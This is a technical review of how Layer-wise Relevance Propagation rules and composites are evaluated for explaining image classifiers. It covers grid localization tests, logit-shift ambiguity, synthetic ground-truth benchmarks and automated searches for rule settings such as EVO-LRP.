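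The good scores on ResNet-152 are surprising because Sixt and colleagues found that heatmaps from a similar composite converged across the whole image on ResNet-50. Two features of the grid test may explain the difference. The grid is twice as wide as a normal input image, so the classes are farther apart. The score also ignores negative relevance, so two heatmaps with the same texture everywhere can both score well if each is positive on a different photograph.

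### What a score for positive relevance misses

Counting only positive relevance puts LRP-0 at a disadvantage. Suppose the correct photograph contains pixel scores of +10 and −8, and a wrong one contains +8 and −10. The scores sum to +2 for the correct photograph, which supports the class, and to −2 for the wrong one, which counts against it. Yet the correct photograph receives only 10/18, or 56%, of the positive relevance.

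This is why blurring a gradient × input map improves its score on VGG-19. Rao and colleagues also compared the scores grid by grid. The rank correlation between the scores of gradient × input at the pixels and those of Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer was 0.20 without blurring and 0.44 with a suitable blur. For Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients between a blank image and the real one, it rose from 0.30 to 0.78. So on VGG-19 the LRP-0 map still contains some information about which region matters, but the signs of single pixels hide it. On ResNet-152, blurring gradient × input raised the correlation only from 0.10 to 0.18.

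Nyiri and Gibaru found that inputs with negative relevance also affect the network's decision and help to locate the object.

In the version of the grid test where each photograph has its own classification layers, LRP-0 and the other methods based on backpropagation placed almost all their relevance on the right photograph. LRP-0 therefore does not give relevance to pixels that have no connection to the output. Its poor score in the ordinary grid comes from pixels that can influence the class score, and nobody knows the correct relevance for those pixels.

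Localization also depends on the network. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) repeats the grid test on five networks with heatmaps that provably stay the same under small changes to the image. Methods based on backpropagation localized well at the pixels on every network except VGG-11. The paper suggests that VGG-11 did worse because it has no skip connections to help the signal reach the input.

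### How positive rules carry signs down to the pixels

Rao and colleagues explain the success of the positive rules by what happens to the sign of relevance. Under z-plus, all shares are zero or positive, so a neuron with positive relevance passes on only positive relevance, and a neuron with negative relevance passes on only negative relevance. The relevance of a pixel is then

R_pixel = Σ_k s_k R_k, with every s_k ≥ 0,

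where k runs over the neurons of the last convolutional layer and s_k is the fraction of neuron k's relevance that reaches the pixel. Suppose the explained class is "dog". A neuron above the dog photograph has a relevance of +3 and one above the cat photograph has −2. If each neuron's relevance stays within its own photograph, every pixel of the dog ends up with zero or positive relevance and every pixel of the cat with zero or negative relevance. The grid score is perfect, whatever the lower layers compute. LRP-0 would split both amounts into large positive and negative parts, leaving positive pixels in both photographs.

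This account is exact for z-plus but only approximate for the gamma rule, which still assigns some negative shares. The example neuron, with contributions of 3, 1 and −3.5, shows why the threshold could lie where it does. When the neuron redistributes one unit of relevance, the absolute values of the shares add up to 15 under LRP-0, 14 with γ = 0.01, 8.8 with γ = 0.1 and 5.7 with γ = 0.25. As γ grows, less positive and negative relevance cancels out, and the sign from the layer above is more likely to survive. One neuron is not enough to predict the threshold for a whole network, but a γ of 0.01 is too small to change much at a neuron whose inputs nearly cancel.

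If the lower layers only pass signs down, as this explanation suggests, the pixel heatmap is largely a more detailed copy of the map at the last convolutional layer. Rao and colleagues conclude that the heatmap misses some of the model's computations because it neglects negative contributions at intermediate layers. They leave open how a rule could include these contributions without bringing back the noise.

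The example neuron, whose output is 0.5, shows how much such a map can leave out. Setting either of the first two inputs to zero makes the sum negative, so the output falls to 0. Setting the third input to zero raises the output to 4. The third input has by far the largest effect, but z-plus gives it no relevance. A localization test would not detect this omission if all three inputs came from the same photograph.

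A defender of z-plus could reply that the rule is meant to show what supports the activation, which the third input does not. This is a reasonable purpose for a heatmap, but narrower than showing everything in the image that affects the decision.

### When the signs at the last layer are arbitrary

If the positive rules carry signs down from the top of the network, those signs limit how good the heatmap can be. *How to Probe* (Gairola, Böhle and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual way of training a classifier leaves the signs partly undetermined.

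The reason is that adding the same number to every logit does not change the softmax probabilities. Adding one fixed set of weights to the last-layer weights of every class shifts the logits in this way. The standard training loss, cross-entropy, depends only on the probabilities, so it stays the same.

Suppose the last layer receives an activation of 3 from a cat photograph and 2 from a dog photograph. The weights are (1, −1) for "cat" and (−1, 1) for "dog", so the logits are 1 and −1. Suppose we then add (−0.5, 2) to the weights of both classes.

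| | Original layer | Shifted layer |
|---|---|---|
| weights for "cat" | (1, −1) | (0.5, 1) |
| logits for "cat" and "dog" | 1 and −1 | 3.5 and 1.5 |
| contributions to "cat" | (3, −2) | (1.5, 2) |
| positive relevance on the cat photograph | 100% | 43% |

Both logits rise by 2.5, so the probabilities stay the same. But the dog photograph, which used to count against "cat", now receives most of the positive relevance for "cat".

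Gairola and colleagues constructed two alternative last layers for a real network. Both gave the same probabilities for every image, but in an example for the class "bighorn", the LRP heatmap scored 65.7% in the grid test with one layer and 11.9% with the other.

They then tested whether a different loss would help. They took ResNet-50 networks with several different kinds of training, froze them, and trained only a new last layer for ImageNet. One version used cross-entropy. The other used binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and so penalizes a shift of all the logits. The grid scores of the LRP heatmaps rose in every case:

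| Training method of the frozen network | Cross-entropy | Binary cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 52% | 92% |
| MoCo v2 | 50% | 80% |
| BYOL | 48% | 66% |
| CLIP | 19% | 51% |

These gains fit the explanation of Rao and colleagues, since changing only the last layer improved attributions at the pixels. Gradient × input, which does not preserve signs on the way down to the input, showed no consistent improvement on ordinary networks. Gairola and colleagues attribute this to shattered gradients. However, Grad-CAM did not improve consistently either, although it stops at the last convolutional layer, so sign preservation probably does not fully explain which methods improved.

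The results also weaken comparisons of LRP scores between networks. Two scores can differ by 40 percentage points because of how one layer was trained, even with the same rules and the same frozen network below it. Comparing rules on a single network is safer, but the signs in the last layer can still raise or lower the score of a rule that preserves signs.

Explaining the difference between two logits would remove the ambiguity, because the added weights cancel. In the example, "cat" minus "dog" has the weights (2, −2) in both versions, and all the positive relevance falls on the cat. This changes the question to why the network scored "cat" above "dog", which is often what the user wants to know.

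### Whether a good model uses only the object

Kohlbrenner and colleagues write that their results verify that composites better represent "the model's reasoning". Their measurements don't fully support this claim, because the researchers assume an ideal model that bases its prediction only on the object, so that a good heatmap would mark only the object.

One test of whether relevance falls on the right object uses real photographs, which contain misleading context. It relies on an occlusion check, in which covering the object lowered the class score more than covering an equal area of background did. The difference was clearest for small objects.

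A weakness of this comparison is that, at a covered area of 20%, it compares images that have lost a small object completely with images that have lost only a narrow margin around a large one. Covering an area also does not remove all its influence because, as Rao and colleagues point out, the shape and position of a blank patch can still affect a network.

Even a perfect occlusion check would show only that the object matters more than its surroundings. Suppose 70% of a network's evidence for "boat" comes from the boat and 30% from the water. A faithful heatmap would then score 0.7. A heatmap that scored 0.9 would understate the water's contribution but rank higher on the test. A program that just coloured in the labelled object would get a perfect score for any network, even an untrained one.

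In 2016, Samek and colleagues used the same ratio to measure how much a classifier relied on context, comparing the relevance inside and outside bounding boxes. They assumed that the heatmap was accurate, whereas Kohlbrenner and colleagues were evaluating the heatmap and assumed that the network relied on the object. If much of the relevance lies outside the box, the ratio alone cannot show whether the rule is poor or the network depends on the background.

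The grid test weakens the assumption but does not remove it. In one grid, two photographs showed different breeds of dog. Covering parts of the second dog changed the score for the first dog's breed, because the breeds share simple features. The test counts relevance on the second dog as an error, even though the network used it. Rao and colleagues found many such cases among the heatmaps that scored low on the test.

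Localization tests are therefore better for detecting bad heatmaps than for confirming good ones. If a network confidently recognizes four photographs and a heatmap spreads its positive relevance evenly over all of them, a user cannot tell where the evidence lies. LRP-0 has this defect at the pixels of a deep network. But a heatmap can score high even if it has lost the inhibition inside the network or the evidence in the background.

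### Pixel masks and the cost of sharper heatmaps

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) repeats the comparison with masks that follow the object's outline, because a box also counts relevance on the background in its corners as correct. The test used 565 ImageNet photographs from 50 classes, with each method's settings chosen for the best localization on 50 other photographs. The best existing method on VGG-16 was the epsilon rule, which placed 61.3% of the relevance inside the mask. On ResNet-50, it was the gamma rule, with 71.1%.

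The VGG-16 result may be consistent with the low score of LRP-0 in 2019, because Kohlbrenner and colleagues used an ε that had no visible effect, whereas tuning can yield one large enough to filter out weakly active neurons.

The paper's own method is a modified alpha-beta rule whose main new setting is a temperature τ. Within the positive and the negative group, the rule raises each contribution to the power 1/τ before dividing the relevance, so a low temperature sends most of the relevance along the strongest connections. For example, positive contributions of 3 and 1 ordinarily get shares of 75% and 25%. With τ = 0.5, the contributions become 9 and 1, and the shares become 90% and 10%.

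With tuned settings, this method put slightly more relevance inside the mask than the best existing method on ResNet-50 (71.9%) and clearly more on VGG-16 (68.5%). But the existing LRP rules did better in pixel flipping on both networks. Still other methods, including Grad-CAM and its relatives, scored best on two localization measures that consider only the highest-scoring pixels, so which method ranks first can depend on the localization measure.

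The drawback of tuning for localization is clearest on ViT-B/16, a transformer that classifies images. The table compares the paper's alpha 2, beta 1 rule before and after tuning.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| relevance inside the mask (higher is better) | 0.509 | 0.711 |
| pixel flipping, first 20% of flips (lower is better) | 6.97 | 7.48 |
| largest change under small image changes (lower is better) | 0.166 | 0.729 |

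Tuning moved far more relevance onto the object, but it made the heatmap slightly worse at identifying the pixels that the class score depends on, as measured by pixel flipping, and more than four times as sensitive to small changes in the image. Pixel flipping has problems, so the small loss in faithfulness is not conclusive, but the test showed no gain. *Playing the Network Backward* warns that sharper heatmaps can remove evidence that the network uses but that lies outside the mask.

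The convolutional networks in these tests are also old. CaffeNet and VGG-16 were already old when Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested them, and the 2026 comparison uses VGG-16 and ResNet-50, with the transformer as its only newer design. The results may not hold for convolutional networks with GELUs, such as ConvNeXt, where z-plus can lose much of the relevance and signs no longer pass down through the layers as simply.

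## Tests on tasks whose relevant inputs are known

In a localization test on photographs, a low score can mean either that the heatmap is poor or that the network relies on the background. Synthetic tasks reduce this problem because researchers generate the data and know which inputs determine the right answer. They train a network until it solves the task almost perfectly, then check whether LRP assigns relevance to those inputs. High accuracy is essential because a network that often fails may be using the wrong inputs, and a faithful heatmap would highlight those instead.

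Four experiments of this kind compare LRP rules, and their rankings conflict. The z-plus rule did best on questions about rendered scenes but did worse than LRP-0 or the epsilon rule in most of the other tests. The rankings seem to conflict mainly because the tasks differ, for example in whether negative evidence counts toward the score.

### Questions about rendered scenes

Osman, Arras and Samek (2020), in *Towards Ground Truth Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, tested explanations of a network that answers questions about pictures. Each computer-generated picture shows three to ten objects on a plain grey surface. Each simple question, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", depends on only one object, and a mask records that object's pixels. The benchmark has 39,761 simple questions about 10,000 pictures. An expanded version, CLEVR-XAI, adds 100,000 complex questions that can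 involve several objects.

The network is a Relation Network. Four convolutional layers reduce the picture to a grid of 7 by 7 positions, and an LSTM turns the question into a list of numbers. Four dense layers then process each pair of positions together with the question. The network adds the results for all pairs, and three more dense layers map the sum to one of 28 answers.

The network answers 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. Osman and colleagues were right to leave out the wrong answers, because a heatmap can score badly even when it shows what caused the error. In one picture, the network called a yellow ball brown, and the LRP heatmap scored zero because it highlighted a small brown cylinder instead of the ball, although the cylinder was probably the real cause of the error.

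They tried the epsilon rule with ε = 0.001, the z-plus rule and mixtures of the two, but reported numerical scores for only two configurations. The table adds gradient × input from the earlier version of the study, because gradient × input should nearly equal the epsilon rule when ε is this small. Mass accuracy is the share of relevance inside the mask, and rank accuracy is the share of the highest-scoring pixels inside it. The target covers only 428 of the 16,384 pixels on average, so a uniform heatmap would have a mass accuracy of about 0.03.

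| Configuration | Result on simple questions |
|---|---|
| z-plus in the hidden layers, box at the pixels | mass 0.85, rank 0.72 |
| z-plus in every layer | mass 0.80, rank 0.69 |
| epsilon in the last three layers, z-plus below, box at the pixels | equal to the best or slightly lower |
| epsilon in all seven dense layers, z-plus in the convolutions | consistently lower than the best |
| epsilon in every layer | very poor |
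| gradient × input | mass 0.29, rank 0.28 |

Osman and colleagues also tried the w-squared and flat rules at the pixels, but the box rule gave the best result. Compared with z-plus in every layer, it raised the share of relevance on the target from 80% to 85% and the share on objects of any kind from 90% to 96%. The box rule therefore mainly removed relevance from the background rather than from the wrong objects. Osman and colleagues found no improvement from merging batch normalization into neighbouring layers, but Pahde and colleagues later found that merging raised rank accuracy on complex questions from 0.54 to 0.63.

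The mass scores depend heavily on how the researchers combine the relevance of a pixel's three colour channels. The scores above use the sum of squares, which gives extra weight to pixels with high relevance. Suppose one pixel on the target has a relevance of 4 and four background pixels have 1 each. Half of the relevance lies on the target, but 16/20, or 80%, of the squared relevance does. With a plain sum, the mass accuracy of z-plus in every layer falls from 0.80 to 0.53, so only about half of its relevance lies on the right object. The mass accuracy of gradient × input falls from 0.29 to 0.15, still below that of z-plus.

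The masks could also be wrong, because the network might use an object's shadow to recognize its shape. Osman and colleagues therefore repeated the test with questions about colour, which the network can read only from the object itself. The best mass accuracy rose only from 0.85 to 0.87, so shadows probably account for little of the missing relevance. The network's uncertainty may account for more, since the score rose to 0.90 when the network gave its answer a probability above 99.999%.

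### Why z-plus finds the right object

On photographs, using z-plus in every layer gives nearly the same heatmap for every class, but it succeeds here, probably because the question enters the network during the forward pass. If a user asks first about a cyan sphere and then about a red cube, the network processes the picture twice, and different neurons become active in the dense layers. The z-plus rule follows the active neurons, so the relevance can move from the sphere to the cube. With a photograph of a cat and a dog, the explanations for the two classes use the same activations and differ only in the choice of output neuron.

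The random-logit test supports this explanation. Pahde and colleagues report that, for simple questions, the heatmaps for the correct answer and a random answer have a similarity of 0.99 to 1.00. The heatmap highlights the sphere, but it looks the same whether the user asks why the network answered "metal" or why it did not answer "rubber".

This also weakens an argument against Sixt and colleagues' convergence result. Osman and colleagues found no sign that convergence harmed the heatmaps of their 12-layer network, and suggest that it may matter mainly in very deep networks. But Sixt and colleagues observed convergence in a network with only six layers, and the random-logit scores suggest that it happens in the Relation Network too. Convergence doesn't lower the benchmark score, because a heatmap only has to show where the evidence is, not which answer it favours.

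The results for the mixtures fit the usual advice to keep signed rules near the output. Using the epsilon rule in the last three layers did little harm to the heatmaps, and none on colour questions. Extending it to the four dense layers that compare positions made the heatmaps worse. An ε of 0.001 probably filters out very little, so with this extension relevance passes through seven layers of nearly unfiltered positive and negative contributions instead of three.

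### Planted patterns in graphs

Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026), in *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, compared four rules on a graph neural network, which works on nodes joined by connections, such as proteins that interact. Each layer updates a node by combining its own value with the sum of its neighbours' values. The tested network has three such layers with ReLUs, followed by an average over the nodes and one linear layer.

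Higgins and colleagues filled small graphs with random values around zero and planted a signal in certain nodes, positive for one class and negative for the other. They used four patterns:

- **Needle:** one node out of eight decides the class.
- **Hub:** in a graph of ten nodes, a central node carries a moderate signal and its neighbours a stronger one.
- **Pathway:** the average of five connected nodes out of twelve decides the class.
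- **Cascade:** the signal grows along a chain of five nodes out of twelve.

In the table, the top-1 rate is how often the node with the highest relevance belongs to the pattern. The top-5 rate is how often at least one of the five nodes with the highest relevance does. The last two columns give the shares of positive relevance and of absolute relevance that fall on the planted nodes.

| Pattern | Rule | Top-1 | Top-5 | Positive share | Absolute share |
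|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | epsilon | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Hub | gamma | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Hub | alpha-beta | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| Hub | z-plus | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Pathway | epsilon | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Pathway | gamma | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Pathway | alpha-beta | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Pathway | z-plus | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
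| Cascade | epsilon | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Cascade | gamma | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Cascade | alpha-beta | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Cascade | z-plus | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Needle | epsilon | 0.27 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Needle | gamma | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Needle | alpha-beta | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Needle | z-plus | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

On the three larger patterns, the epsilon and gamma rules always ranked a planted node first, while the other two rules did so in 60% to 64% of the graphs. The top-5 rate is less informative because, with five planted nodes out of twelve, a random order would put at least one of them in the top five 97% of the time.

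Z-plus probably does poorly because Higgins and colleagues define it to set negative inputs to zero as well as negative weights. In one of the two classes, the planted nodes have negative values, so they should receive little or no relevance in the first layer. Most of the relevance would go to other nodes whose values are positive by chance. A rule that works for only one of two equally common classes would have a top-1 rate of about 0.5, not far below the observed 0.60 to 0.64.

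The definition based on contributions does not exclude negative inputs. The experiment is therefore a reason not to discard negative inputs, but only weak evidence against z-plus itself. The alpha-beta result is also hard to interpret because Higgins and colleagues state only that α − β = 1, not which values they used.

The table does not establish a difference between epsilon and gamma either. When Higgins and colleagues tested the epsilon rule again on the pathway task, in a separate comparison with other explanation methods, it placed 72% of the absolute relevance on the planted nodes, compared with 89% in the table. This difference of 17 percentage points between two tests of the same rule is far larger than the two points separating epsilon from gamma.

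The low scores of all four rules on the needle task in the table probably reflect a poorly trained network more than a weakness of LRP on sparse signals. The network classified only 80% of the graphs correctly, although the sign of a single value decides the class. In the separate comparison, where the network made no errors on this task, the epsilon rule ranked the right node first in 70% of the graphs and gave it 65% of the absolute relevance. The differences between the four rules are too small to rank them, since top-1 rates of 0.27 and 0.33 correspond to 12 and 15 of the 45 test graphs.

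### A climate task with positive and negative contributions

The masks in CLEVR-XAI and the planted nodes show which inputs should receive relevance, but not whether that relevance should be positive or negative. *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience* (Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes, 2021) introduces a benchmark in which each input has a known positive or negative contribution.

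The inputs imitate maps of sea surface temperature, with 458 grid points that show how far each temperature lies above or below its average. The output is a sum of separate functions, one for each point:

F(x) = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C₄₅₈(x₄₅₈).

Each function consists of straight segments with different slopes and equals zero at the average temperature. The true contribution of point i, relative to a map where every temperature is average, is therefore C_i(x_i). Because the slopes differ, unusual warmth at a point can have a different effect from unusual cold.

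Mamalakis and colleagues generated a million such maps and trained a dense network with six hidden layers, which explained just over 99% of the variance in the output. They then correlated each heatmap with the true contributions for 100,000 test maps.

The average correlation between LRP-0's relevances and the true contributions was about 0.8. The z-plus rule did worse, partly because it gives every input the sign of the prediction. In one example with a positive prediction, the Atlantic lowered the output, but z-plus gave the whole ocean positive relevance. Even when Mamalakis and colleagues ignored the signs of the true contributions, the correlation for z-plus in this example was only 0.58, compared with 0.82 for LRP-0 with the signs included.

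In a linear model, z-plus leaves out the inputs that lower the output, but it doesn't necessarily do so in a network with hidden layers. Suppose one hidden neuron computes x₁ + x₂, another computes x₂, and the output is the first minus twice the second. For the inputs (3, 1), the hidden values are 4 and 1, and the output is 2. For positive inputs, the network computes x₁ − x₂, so the true contributions here are 3 and −1.

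LRP-0 gives exactly these values. The z-plus rule assigns no relevance to the second hidden neuron, because its contribution to the output is negative, and assigns all of it to the first. The inputs then receive 1.5 and 0.5, so x₂ appears to support the output even though it lowers it. An input can therefore receive positive relevance under z-plus just because it activates a neuron that supports the output, even if the input's overall effect is negative.

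The benchmark favours LRP-0 in some ways. The true contributions are zero wherever the input is zero, and LRP-0 also gives such inputs no relevance. The output contains no interactions between grid points, so there is always a correct way to divide it among them. Mamalakis and colleagues tested each rule only on its own, and the network has no convolutional layers, where composites usually switch to positive rules.

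### Circles against squares

*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* presents a later benchmark by the same researchers that does include a composite. Each 65-by-65-pixel image contains circular and square frames, and the network decides which kind covers more area. For the answer "squares", the pixels of the square frames should have positive relevance and those of the circular frames negative relevance. The network has three convolutional and three dense layers and classifies just over 99% of the test images correctly.

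The researchers describe two images in detail. The correlations with the true contributions were roughly:

- 0.8 to 0.9 for a composite with LRP-0 in the dense layers and z-plus in the convolutional layers
- 0.7 for the same composite with the flat rule in the lowest layers
- 0.5 to 0.6 for LRP-0 in every layer
- 0.1 to 0.2 for z-plus in every layer

Across many test images, the composite again did best and z-plus worst. LRP-0 usually gave the frames the right sign, but its heatmaps were noisy. The z-plus heatmaps were smooth but marked every frame as positive. The composite combines the accuracy of LRP-0's signs with the smoothness of z-plus because, as in the grid test, z-plus carries the signs set by the dense layers down to the right places.

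The researchers also explained the rejected answer "squares" for an image in which the circle covered more area. The logit for this answer was negative, so z-plus gave negative relevance to all the frames. The composite correctly gave positive relevance to the squares and negative relevance to the circle.

However, the composite's high score depends on how the images are encoded. In the original images, the frames have the value 1 and the background 0. The researchers repeated the shift test of Kindermans and colleagues by subtracting 1 from every pixel and adjusting the biases, so the frames became 0. The composite without the flat rule then assigned no relevance to the body of the frames and highlighted only their edges. With the flat rule, the heatmap stayed the same. A new network trained on the shifted images gave very similar results, so the bias adjustment did not cause the effect.

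For such images, a high correlation in the original encoding is partly luck, because the inputs that should receive no relevance happen to be zero. The flat rule does not depend on these zeros, but it lowers the score in the original encoding. The researchers did not test the box rule, which also passes the shift test.

### Why the rankings differ

The table compares the four experiments.

| Task | Layers with weights | Known signs | Best rules tested | Weakest rule |
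|---|---|---|---|---|
| rendered scenes | 4 convolutional, 7 dense | no | z-plus with box | epsilon |
| graphs, larger patterns | 3 graph layers, 1 linear | no | epsilon and gamma | z-plus or alpha-beta |
| climate maps | 7 dense | yes | LRP-0 | z-plus |
| circles and squares | 3 convolutional, 3 dense | yes | LRP-0 above z-plus | z-plus |

The z-plus rule scores low on the climate maps and the frames because the true contributions there can be positive or negative. The graph results need a different explanation, since the score in that experiment ignores the sign of relevance. There, the inputs can be positive or negative, and z-plus discards the negative ones. Neither problem arises on rendered scenes, where pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the mask marks only location.

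The number of classes seems to matter less than whether one image contains evidence for competing outputs. The Relation Network has 28 possible answers, but the question directs it to one object before it chooses among them. The frames task has two classes, but most images contain evidence for both, and z-plus cannot separate the evidence for one from the evidence for the other. The frames task therefore resembles the photograph of a cat and a dog more closely than CLEVR-XAI does, although CLEVR-XAI looks more realistic.

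Depth probably explains part of the result for the signed rules. They did well in the graph network, which has only four layers with weights, and poorly in the Relation Network, which has eleven. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* also contains a test on simulated weather maps, using a network almost twice as deep as the one for circles and squares. The LRP-0 heatmap in that test was too noisy to interpret. But the network was trained on 2,370 images instead of 450,000 and was right only 62% of the time, so depth may not be the only cause.

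Depth alone does not predict the order either, since LRP-0 had a higher correlation on the climate maps, with a seven-layer network, than on the frames, with a six-layer one. The climate network is dense and learned a sum of separate effects, while the frame network had to recognize shapes. No experiment varied depth while keeping the task and scoring the same, so the results cannot show how much each difference matters.

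A composite with a signed rule in the last few layers and z-plus in the layers below avoided the worst failures in both experiments that tested one. It was best on circles and squares, and equal to the best or slightly behind it on rendered scenes. The graph and climate experiments did not test such a composite, so they give no reason to replace it with a single rule in an image classifier. They support using LRP-0 or the epsilon rule when a network is fairly shallow and its inputs can be negative.

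### From synthetic tasks to natural data

A network can learn a different rule from the one that generated the data. In the climate benchmark, this can happen because temperatures at neighbouring points are correlated. As an extreme case, suppose two points always have the same temperature and only one of them affects the output. A network that gives half the weight to each would predict perfectly, and a faithful heatmap would divide the relevance between them, but the benchmark would count this as an error. Mamalakis and colleagues used a million samples to bring the network close to the true function, but they acknowledge that the two are never identical.

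This problem is likely to be worse in photographs. A boat usually appears with water, and a dog's ears, fur and nose all support the same class. A network can be accurate using any of several combinations of these clues. The synthetic tasks are designed to avoid this redundancy, with plain backgrounds or an output that is a simple sum. A rule that finds the one relevant object on a grey surface may still divide relevance badly among several overlapping clues.

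The networks are also much smaller than most image classifiers, and all of them use ReLUs. None of the four experiments tests whether a rule can separate hundreds of similar classes, or how it behaves in a network with GELUs.

*FunnyBirds* (2023) describes a dataset that is closer to ordinary image classification. It has 50,000 training images and 500 test images of 50 artificial bird species, and it records which pixels belong to the beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. Researchers can remove one of these parts and measure how the class score changes, which tests what the trained network uses rather than what the task's designers expected it to use. Every complete bird has all five parts, so removing one never turns it into another valid species. Sixt and colleagues found composites weakest at showing which details of a single animal distinguish one class from another, and these images could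 test that ability.

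## Searching for the best rule settings with quality metrics

Once a metric gives each heatmap a score, a computer can try thousands of rule settings and keep the one with the best average score. Such searches support favouring positive contributions in the lowest layers. They have not found a composite that is best in general, because the best setting depends on the metric, and even on the colour used to replace removed pixels.

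### A grid search on VGG-13

Pahde and colleagues searched over settings of the gamma rule for a VGG-13 with batch normalization. They divided the network into four groups: convolutional layers 1 to 3, 4 to 7 and 8 to 10, and the dense layers of the classifier. Each group had its own γ, chosen from 0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 10, so the rule could range from LRP-0 almost to z-plus. They tried all 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations on both the original and the canonized network, 2,592 settings in all, and scored the heatmaps for faithfulness, localization, sparseness, robustness and class sensitivity.

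Robustness depended mainly on γ in the three lowest layers, and γ in the other groups had no effect. Class sensitivity depended mostly on γ in the classifier. Both results fit the usual reasons for using composites, since the dense layers separate the classes and the lowest layers add most of the noise.

A high γ in the lowest layers improved faithfulness, localization and sparseness, which Pahde and colleagues attribute to less noisy heatmaps. But the best combination of all four values differed for each measure, and the resulting heatmaps looked different too.

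Canonization, which merges the normalization layers into adjacent layers, strongly affected which γ in the lowest layers gave the most faithful heatmaps. A value tuned on the original network may therefore be a poor choice for the canonized one.

The published curves show averages. For each value of γ in one group, Pahde and colleagues averaged the scores over all 216 combinations of values in the other three groups. Such averages can hide interactions between groups. Suppose there were only two groups, each with a low or a high γ, and these scores:

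| | Upper group low | Upper group high |
|---|---|---|
| Lower group low | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Lower group high | 0.4 | 0.3 |

On average, a high γ is better than a low one in both the lower group (0.35 against 0.30) and the upper group (0.40 against 0.25). But using a high γ in both groups gives only 0.3, while the best combination gives 0.5. Choosing the best value for each group from the averaged curves may therefore miss the best composite.

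The grid also has no γ values between 0 and 0.1. In the localization test of Rao and colleagues, heatmaps changed from poor to good between 0.01 and 0.1, so the grid skips the range where a small change in γ may matter most.

### Smaller values of gamma

Maess, Montavon and colleagues searched this range in *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025). On VGG-16, they used the box rule in the first layer and the gamma rule in the remaining layers of the first three convolutional groups. They tried 11 values of γ on 100 images. They also tested a small network for handwritten digits, with the gamma rule in every layer except the last.

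They wanted a score that covers both noise and class sensitivity. For one image, they make a heatmap for every class, scale each so that its values add up to 1, and put the heatmaps side by side as the columns of a matrix. A standard method, singular value decomposition, then breaks the matrix into separate patterns and gives each a size, σ₁ for the largest, σ₂ for the next, and so on. A large σ₁ means that relevance can grow greatly on its way to the pixels, which usually appears as noise. If all the other sizes are close to zero, the heatmaps for all classes are copies of one pattern. Their stability-sensitivity score is

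√(σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁.

It equals 1 if every class has the same heatmap. For 1,000 classes, it could in principle reach √1000, or about 32.

They compared this score with pixel flipping and with entropy, which measures how widely relevance is spread across a heatmap. They stopped pixel flipping after removing 5% of the image and filled in the removed parts using the surrounding pixels.

| Measure | Best γ on VGG-16 | Best γ on the digit network |
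|---|---|---|
| stability-sensitivity score | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| pixel flipping | 0.3 | 0.07 |
| entropy | 0.3 | 0.10 |

On VGG-16, the best values differ by a factor of more than seven. In the example heatmaps that Maess and colleagues discuss, γ = 0.3 is too high, giving little noise but low class sensitivity. Pixel flipping can't detect the low class sensitivity because it follows the score of only one class.

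The best stability-sensitivity score for LRP on VGG-16 was only 1.24, which implies that the largest pattern accounts for 1/1.24², or about 65%, of the sum of squares in the matrix. The heatmaps for different classes therefore still have much in common at the best γ.

Maess and colleagues also derive a limit on the noise. Let c be the largest ratio of negative to positive contributions at any active neuron in a layer. The total absolute relevance can then grow in that layer by a factor of at most

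1 + 2c / (1 − c + γ).

For the example neuron, the factor falls from 15 at γ = 0 to 11.6 at γ = 0.04 and 5.7 at γ = 0.25, and further increases in γ reduce it by less and less. The formula shows why noise falls, but not how quickly class sensitivity falls. Maess and colleagues measured that experimentally.

Their score has a weakness as a search target because it doesn't measure how well the heatmap matches what the network does. A program that divides the pixels into ten equal blocks and assigns one to each digit, whatever the image shows, would produce ten equally large patterns and score √10, or about 3.16. LRP reached only 1.18 on the digit network. A search with enough free parameters could approach such a solution. This is less likely when only γ varies, but the score still needs a faithfulness test alongside it.

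### EVO-LRP, an evolutionary search

A grid becomes impractical if every layer has its own setting. VGG-16 has 16 layers with weights, and six possible values for each would give about 2.8 trillion combinations. Zhang, Santacruz and colleagues (2025), in *EVO-LRP*, instead used an algorithm called covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES), which tests a small sample of settings and uses the results to decide where to sample next:

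1. Start with a guess for all 16 values.
2. Draw 100 candidates at random from a bell-shaped distribution around the guess.
3. Compute heatmaps with each candidate and score them with the chosen metric.
4. Move the centre of the distribution towards the best candidates, and widen it in the directions in which they tend to lie.
5. Repeat for up to 300 rounds.

Step 4 lets the algorithm learn which settings to change together. For example, if a higher α in one layer helps only when α in the next layer falls, later candidates will tend to combine the two changes. The algorithm needs only the scores, not their derivatives, so it can work with almost any metric.

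Zhang and colleagues tuned the settings on 64 ImageNet images. In one search, every layer used the alpha-beta rule with its own α of at least 1. In the other, every layer used the epsilon rule with its own ε between 0 and 1. The searches used metrics for faithfulness, sparseness and sensitivity to small image changes. Their comparison includes LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's responses to altered copies of the image.

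| Method | Faithfulness (higher is better) | Sparseness (higher is better) | Sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| tuned alpha-beta | 1.46 | 0.670 | 0.273 |
| tuned epsilon | 0.058 | 0.723 | 0.852 |
| LRP-0 | 0.086 | 0.492 | 1.16 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.070 | 0.481 | 0.662 |
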